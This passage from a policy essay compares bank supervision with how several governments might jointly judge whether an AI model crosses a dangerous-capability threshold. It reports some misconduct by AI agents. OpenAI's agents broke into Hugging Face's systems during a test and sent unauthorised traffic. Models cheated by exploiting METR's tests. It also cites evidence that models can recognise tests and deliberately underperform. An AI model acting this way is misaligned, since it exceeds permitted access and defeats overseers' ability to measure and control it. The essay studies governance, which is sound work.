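The institutes also work together through a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. In its joint exercises, institutes from several countries test the same models and compare their methods. The members do not issue a common finding that a model has passed a threshold.

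| | Measures | Judges against a threshold | Attaches consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Runs most of the tests | Applies thresholds it wrote | Adds safeguards, limits access, delays or stops work |
| US federal government | Classified cyber tests; CAISSI's work | NSA Director | Mostly by agreement, but has used export controls |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests with developers' cooperation | No binding finding | No power to do so |
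| European Commission | Can run its own evaluations | Can judge the risk to the EU | Can restrict access to the EU market |
| International network | Joint exercises | No common finding | No power to do so |

### Home states and host states

The bank supervisors' terms "home" and "host" fit AI fairly well. The home state is the country where a developer is based and trains its models, and the host states are the countries where people use those models. The United States is the home state of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Britain, Australia and the EU countries are among their hosts.

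In June the home state acted alone. The Commerce Department needed no other government's agreement to suspend the two Claude models or to restore them, although customers in every host state lost access. A home supervisor that rejects a bank's model rejects it for the whole group, whereas the Commerce Department distinguished between Americans and foreigners. A home state may have good security reasons for doing that, but it ought to worry host states, because they cannot easily tell whether such an order reflects a danger to everyone or a wish to keep a useful technology at home.

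A host state is closer to the host of a bank's branch than to the host of a subsidiary. It usually has no separate local version of the model to examine, and the people who trained the model, its test records and the systems it runs on may all be abroad. It can refuse access if its law allows, as EU law does. But this gives it only limited protection, because a criminal in another country can still use the model to attack computers in the host state.

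The danger can also begin before a developer puts a model on the market. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many steps of its own.) OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Only the home state is well placed to supervise a training run or a test like that one, but the computers at risk could be in any country.

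A host government may hear of a problem late. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of a breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Australia depended on the company itself for this information, whereas British and Dutch supervisors had depended on Iceland's supervisor for information about Icesave.

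American agencies have since published advice on such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, including coordinating with affected parties and notifying government.

In a 2026 letter, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the leading economies, also warned of gaps in authorities' powers. The Medicare case is an example for a host state, because a government can hardly respond to an incident that nobody is required to report to it.

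### One model, several scores

Better powers would not produce a single answer, because careful assessors can test the same model and get very different results.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting the test instead of doing the task.

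The way an assessor counts cheating can change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the assessor discards the three cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model falls below 50% only under the first rule.

A more generous rule can change the time horizon far more than it changes the success rate. Suppose the success rate falls by 5 percentage points each time the tasks double in length. If the rule adds 20 points at every length, with no change in what the model does, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time doubles four times. The horizon becomes 16 times longer, rising from 11.3 hours to about 181 hours.

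Which rule is right depends on the danger in question. Someone who wants to know whether the model could do a researcher's job should count cheating as failure. Someone who fears that it will break out of a controlled environment might regard the cheating as the most important result of all. If a threshold stood at 24 hours, the first assessor would report that GPT-5.6 Sol was below it and the second that it was well above. (METR considers anything over 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures are better evidence that the model has outgrown the test than of how far.)

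GPT-6 Astra raises a similar problem, because its score on ARC-AGI-3 differed widely between two set-ups. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7% in its standard set-up and 99.9% in another, which used features designed by OpenAI to help the model manage its working memory. ARC-AGI-3 tests general reasoning, not dangerous skills, but a gap like this would pose the same problem in a test of dangerous skills.

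The standard set-up compares Astra with other companies' models more fairly. The second better shows what Astra can do with good tools, which matters more if the worry is a determined attacker who will build or steal the best ones available. A home state that used the first and a host state that used the second could disagree about whether Astra reaches a 90% threshold, even if neither made a mistake.

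The gap between the two scores is 37 points. Opus 5.5 is 29 points short of the mark on the engineering test that Anthropic uses as evidence that the model cannot replace its researchers. There is no particular reason to think this test is as sensitive to its set-up as ARC-AGI-3, but to find out, another government would need Anthropic's cooperation to run it in more than one way.

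## What a joint determination on AI capabilities could take from bank supervision

Several writers want governments to supervise AI developers roughly as they supervise banks, but they say little about how authorities in different countries would make joint decisions.

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* defines supervision as public servants' powers to demand information from a company without opening a formal investigation and to use their own judgement about how to act on it. A law would forbid some activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills concedes that supervisors might defer too much to the industry, act arbitrarily, or attract hackers because of what they know. The full article,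 *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can work.

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills, adds that each developer should have its own team of supervisors. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups. Only three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, so dedicated teams would be affordable. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, on the assumption that regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules.

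*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting without a law. A developer would sign a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed environment. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, so that no developer paid its own supervisor directly. The paper borrows openly from banking but warns that the comparison with a bank supervisor does not hold across national borders.

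Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, stays closest to the bank rules. Each model's potential for damage would be scored by multiplying its effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach. Higher scores would bring stricter controls, just as riskier loans bring higher capital requirements. Each country would have its own coordinator, and the coordinators would use one reporting format and recognise each other's work. Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025), in *From principles to practice*, want regulators to form a "community of practice" that shares knowledge and tools. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a plan for developers themselves to coordinate pauses based on test results.

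None of these proposals appears to include a college of national authorities for one developer, or a procedure for reaching a joint finding in such a college. The procedure below is therefore an extrapolation from the bank rules. Nobody has tried it, and the figures in its examples are invented.

### Assembling the procedure

Suppose a developer in country A sells access to its models in countries B and C. The three governments want to agree on whether its newest model has reached a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities.

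The developer would send one file to A's authority, which would lead the work. The file would contain the developer's test results and give access to the model, including a version without safeguards, because testing a model with safeguards mostly measures the safeguards. Host authorities would benefit greatly because they would see the evidence when the home authority did, instead of hearing about a problem when the developer chose to tell them. The developer could give all three authorities access on the same day to avoid the forwarding delays that some bank supervisors complained of. A's authority would still keep the timetable and write the draft.

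The authorities would then check that the file was complete. They would need to limit this check to a few days and one round of questions, whereas the bank procedure allows six weeks and unlimited rounds, and to publish a list of what a file must contain. They would have to revise the list as they learned, because developers could leave things out if it were too short, and a suspicious authority could use a long one as an excuse for delay.

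The most important rule in this part of the bank procedure is that a bank may not use its model until it has permission, so a missing document delays the bank. An AI developer can normally release a model while governments are still testing it. An AI procedure would therefore need a standstill during which the developer could neither release the model nor let it act outside a sealed environment. The second restriction is needed because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

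Dividing the work is harder for AI than for banking. A host bank supervisor knows its country's borrowers and courts, so it naturally examines those, but an AI model is much the same everywhere. Local knowledge still matters in some cases, such as the software that runs a country's power grid. Otherwise, the authorities would mostly divide the work by skill. They have more reason than bank supervisors to duplicate the central test, and they should do so, because two teams that try different methods are more likely to find a hidden ability.

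The authorities would need equal access for that to help. Mehta suggests weighting testing hours by access, with placeholder weights of 1.0 for full access to a model's internals, 0.4 for a connection with generous limits and 0.2 for an ordinary user's connection. If A's authority tests for 200 hours with full access and C's for 400 hours as an ordinary user, A's work counts as 200 hours and C's as 80. Full access also raises the risk that someone steals the model. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that supervisors examine a model's internals at the company's offices and take no copy away.

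Each authority would write its finding, with reasons, before seeing the others'. This departs from the bank procedure, but it would make it harder for hosts to stay silent and follow the home authority, as they do in some colleges. Some of the reasons would have to stay secret, because a full account of how a model breaks into a network could be used as instructions for doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues have a sensible rule for their own decision records, which allows a record's contents to be kept secret but not its existence.

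### One model, three authorities

Suppose the agreed threshold is the ability to break into at least half of all networks of a certain standard without human help. The authorities have secretly built 20 such networks to test for this ability. They have 21 days from receiving a complete file.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer sends the file to all three authorities |
| 4 March | B's authority reports that the version without safeguards is missing |
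| 5 March | The developer supplies it; the 21 days begin |
| 18 March | Testing ends, and each authority records its finding |
| 19 March | The authorities exchange reports |
| 26 March | Joint determination due |

The model breaks into seven networks in tests by A's authority, eight in tests by C's and 12 in tests by B's. A's and C's authorities used the developer's standard tools, while B's specialists spent a week writing better software to help the model plan and keep notes. So B's authority finds that the model has crossed the threshold, and the other two find that it has not.

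The three results are not equally good measurements of the same thing, because a success proves that the model can do something, whereas a failure may only mean that the tester chose poor tools. A vote would ignore this difference and clear the model. So would an average, because nine networks out of 20 is less than half. Also, with only 20 networks in the test, a model that could break into exactly half of all such networks would still score eight or fewer about a quarter of the time, so C's result is only weak evidence against B's.

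A's authority objects that few attackers could write software as good as that of B's authority. B's authority replies that one such attacker would be enough. C's authority suspects that B's is right but has no time to repeat the test. On 26 March, the authorities have no joint determination.

Bank supervisors in this position can often compromise by approving a model on conditions. The AI authorities could similarly agree to let the developer release the model to vetted customers and require it to resubmit the model in two months. If A's authority refused even that, a default rule would have to apply. Suppose the rule is that any authority's finding extends the standstill by four weeks, to 23 April, while a panel of outside experts reviews the dispute.

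The panel would first have to know what kind of attacker the threshold refers to. If the governments never specified one, A and B disagree about policy, which experts can't settle for them. If the threshold refers to a well-funded criminal group, the panel can ask all three authorities to run the model together, with B's software, on 40 new networks. If the model broke into 23 of them, A's authority would have few arguments left. If it broke into only 14, the panel could end the halt early, because a model that met the threshold would break into 14 or fewer no more than about 4% of the time.

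The EBA took three months to settle the Romanian resolution dispute in much the same way, by sending both sides back to do more work.

### Six months is too long

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a capability index that combines the results of many tests. Leading models have held first place on it for a median of seven weeks. If every leader lasted that long and a model were submitted on its first day at the top, the lead would change three times before a six-month deadline expired. OpenAI gave its first warning about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026 and began releasing the model 27 days later, on 3 September.

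In the example, the 21-day timetable just fits, with the joint determination due 25 days after the developer first sends the file. But if the dispute runs until the halt expires, the whole procedure takes 53 days, four days longer than the seven weeks.

A late finding still has some use, because people go on using a model after newer ones overtake it. A model that can break into power stations in March can still do it in September. A late finding is much less useful if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can take them back.

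A short deadline also produces worse answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the time it takes to check a model, which ends with the planned review, from the time it takes to understand one, which may never end. They note that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. If people inside the company needed two months, three weeks may not be enough for outsiders. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The three governments could then use those figures to choose a deadline instead of guessing.

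Another way to save time is to sort changes by importance, as the bank rules do. An AI developer could submit a new file only for a new model or a major new ability, and notify the authorities of smaller updates. But an update that looks minor can matter a great deal. In the example, better software around the model raised its score from seven networks to 12, with no change to the model itself.

### Three rules for a disagreement

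If bank supervisors can't agree on a bank's internal model, the home supervisor decides. The AI authorities could copy that rule, decide by majority, or let any one authority's finding trigger a temporary halt. These rules differ in how often they lead to releasing a dangerous AI model or halting a safe one.

Suppose each of three authorities has a 70% chance of recognising a model that has crossed the threshold and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging one that has not, and that their errors are independent. The chance that a majority recognises a model that has crossed the threshold is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78.4%. The chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

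To compare the costs, suppose also that one model in ten is dangerous, that releasing a dangerous one costs €20bn, and that halting a safe one costs €125m a week. After a halt, a longer review correctly determines whether the model is dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models halted | Expected cost if a halt lasts four weeks | Expected cost if it lasts six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
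| Home authority decides | 30% | 10% | €645m | €893m |
| Majority decides | 21.6% | 2.8% | €445m | €514m |
| Any one finding halts the model | 2.7% | 27.1% | €176m | €847m |

(For example, the €176m is 0.1 × 2.7% × €20bn for missed dangers, plus 0.9 × 27.1% × €500m for false alarms.)

If a halt lasts four weeks, letting any single authority stop the model leads to the smallest losses. If it lasts six months, majority rule does better, because the single-authority rule would keep so many safe models idle. The two rules lead to equal losses when a halt lasts about 14 weeks. Letting one authority stop a model therefore makes sense only if halts are short, which requires quick reviews.

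The home rule does worst in both columns, but this depends on all three authorities being equally good at recognising dangerous models. Suppose A's authority has full access and recognises 90% of them, while B's and C's have ordinary connections and recognise half. A majority vote then misses 30% of dangerous models, compared with 10% for A's authority alone. Giving hosts a vote without full access could therefore make the joint decision worse than the home authority's own. Letting any one authority stop the model would still reduce the misses to 2.5%.

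A home authority may also be less inclined to find a problem. German supervisors seem to have been lenient with large banks, and A's government might be lenient with a developer that brings jobs, tax revenue and military advantage.

The assumption that the authorities err independently matters even more. If all three rely on the developer's tools, they will tend to make the same mistake, so it hardly matters which rule they use. Mehta cites evidence that some advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, so a model might also fool all three at once.

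False alarms become more common as the group grows. If ten authorities each independently misjudge 10% of safe models, 65% of safe models would be halted by at least one of them. A host authority might also halt a model to help a local competitor or to extract a concession. The group could require an authority that halts a model to show evidence that another authority can reproduce, and forbid it from halting the same model twice on the same evidence.

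Rosenbacke and colleagues compare their proposal to a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" from any station holds the rocket. Unlike the people in a control room, rival governments may not all want the project to succeed. But the proposal also includes two safeguards that would suit an international procedure. Only an independent body could extend an emergency stop, and the developer would have the right to a fast appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold for stopping avoids both errors, since a low one disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through.

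The Credit Suisse case points to a different weakness, which is that a supervisor may recognise danger and still not act. The Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years and had broad powers, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. A 70% chance of recognising danger does little good if the authority then hesitates. Letting any authority stop an AI model on its own reduces this risk, because only one of them has to be willing to act.

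### What a host can withhold

Unlike a bank's host supervisor, B's AI authority may have no local subsidiary to restrict, since the developer can serve customers in B without one. The authority can threaten to shut the developer out of B's market, but how effective that threat is depends on the market's size.

Suppose B and C each provide 5% of the same €125m a week, and B orders a four-week halt that would cost the developer €500m worldwide. If the developer ignores the order and B shuts it out for a year, it loses €325m, so it would do better to ignore B. If C also promises to enforce B's finding, the loss rises to €650m, and the developer would do better to comply.

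This is the best reason for small host countries to want a joint procedure. It depends on C keeping its promise when its own businesses want the new model, but not on A's goodwill. If customers would buy a few weeks later anyway, a delay costs the developer less than €125m, and it has even more reason to comply.

Countries with large markets have more choice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that rules aimed at the frontier would fall mainly on international companies and spare smaller domestic ones. A host could therefore impose substantial supervision with little direct burden on its own developers, although it would still risk losing access to foreign models.

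A country could also withhold advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes access to them the main incentive for joining its proposed international schemes, since nobody can train a leading model without these chips. But few countries control the supply, so withholding chips would help governments that are already powerful more than it would help B.

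### No common rulebook or court

The bank procedure rests on EU law, which gives the supervisors common definitions and a court that can interpret the rules, whereas A, B and C have neither.

The lack of common definitions may be the easiest part to fix. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that developers' and campaigners' thresholds are largely qualitative or based on capability, so two authorities could read the same results differently in good faith. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive common thresholds. For misuse, it starts from the expected harm, accounting for how a model could cause it and how the developer releases the model. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, though with large uncertainties, and a simple one for automated AI research, based on how much a model speeds up progress. It makes less progress on biological weapons, because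 the data are scarcer and it still needs experts to estimate how much a model helps at each stage.

Even a precise definition would not settle how countries respond to a finding. The three countries could share the finding but choose their responses separately, so that A limits the model to vetted users while B bans it. Bank supervisors do something similar when they fail to agree on extra capital. Separate responses work less well for AI, because someone can use a model that is freely available in A to attack computers in B.

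The governments could instead sign a treaty, or each could pass a law that gives effect to the group's findings. Borgogno and Perrazzelli warn that shared principles achieve little if countries apply them differently, and they think a comprehensive international agreement on AI is unlikely in the near future. Without a common court, a government that disliked a finding could ignore it or repeal its own law. The other members could exclude that government from the group, but if it was A's, they would also lose access to the developer. A joint determination would therefore bind the home state mainly for as long as it chose to comply.

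Another difference, which no treaty can remove, is that supervisors can eventually compare a bank's estimate of defaults with the defaults that occur. A finding that an AI model is dangerous may never be tested if the safeguards work, and a finding that it is safe may be tested only by a disaster. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to a failing bank, but nothing comparable exists for an AI system that has got out of control.

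### Training outside the group

Banking groups moved lending into countries outside their supervisors' cooperation agreements, and an AI developer could do the same with training. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a developer facing a costly stop might withdraw from its contract, restructure, or move the work to a country the contract doesn't cover.

A, B and C can write the procedure to make the move less attractive. If they require a determination before anyone may sell a model to their residents, the requirement applies wherever the developer trained the model. They could also attach duties to the company instead of the model, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends for large AI developers. A company headquartered in A would then have to submit a model it trained in country D, even if it used the model only internally.

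Neither rule would reach a company based in D that sold nothing in the group's countries, or one that published its weights for anyone to download. Mehta thinks that agreement between the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter companies from moving. That is plausible for American companies, which are few enough to watch individually. But *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that frontier AI is effectively confined to the United States and China. Leaving China out of the group would exclude some of the world's most capable developers, while including it would mean letting rivals test each other's best models.

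A developer's competitors could gain from a halt too. If a four-week halt in A let a company in D take the lead, the group might no longer be able to examine the leading model. Rosenbacke and colleagues would bring their strictest rules into force only when a set number of developers had signed, just as many treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. That helps among companies willing to sign, but it doesn't address the others.

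### The case for deciding nationally

Given these difficulties, each country might do better to make its own determinations. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning the national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that can enforce safety standards. A national authority can act on the day it finds a problem, answers to voters who will bear some of the consequences, and can use intelligence it would never share with foreigners. The American scheme already relies on secret tests and a secret threshold, which the National Security Agency seems unlikely to share with ten other governments.

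Countries also need to set up national authorities before those authorities can cooperate. Borgogno and Perrazzelli argue for building coordination within countries first, partly because regulators lack staff who understand the technology. If the authorities in a college couldn't test a model themselves, they would have to rely on the developer's own results.

Much of this argument is about order, and a joint procedure could come second. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, but A's authority could keep its classified tests to itself and still give B and C the access to run their own. The weakest part of the case for national determinations is that they serve A much better than B. Without an agreement, B's authority depends on whatever access the developer or A's government allows, and its finding has little effect outside B. A's government can cut off B's users overnight without explanation,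 as the American government did in June 2026.

The joint procedure need not prevent a country from being stricter. If A, B and C agreed that an AI model was below the threshold, B could still refuse it. Norway similarly set a floor for mortgage risk weights without contesting any bank's model.

### The case for one international body

A single body would avoid much of the bargaining. It could set one threshold, employ the best testers and give one answer, and small countries would benefit from expertise they could not afford. The ECB's experience offers some support for this, since the large banks' favourable treatment mostly disappeared when it took over from the German supervisors.

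*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that a global supervisor would have significant advantages but is unlikely, because it would be completely unprecedented. It predicts that national supervisors will instead work under an international layer that checks whether they meet common standards, as in nuclear power and finance. Belfield similarly envisages an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor domestic regimes. In either design, national authorities would still examine the models and need a way to settle a dispute like the one between A and B.

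A body that made the determinations itself would have the opposite weakness to a college, because no second authority could object when it missed a dangerous model. If it had the same 70% chance of recognising one, it would miss 30% of them. It could recover some of the benefit of independent tests by hiring several teams and keeping them apart, but the teams would share an employer, a budget and probably a method. In banking, models of less risky loans became worse at identifying future defaulters after the ECB took charge of supervision.

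Concentrating power is also dangerous. Mehta worries that a national coordinator could use safety reports to spy on developers, demand secret access to their systems or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta proposes legal limits on how the data is used, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. An international body would hold the same information about every leading developer, but no legislature above it could let its powers lapse.
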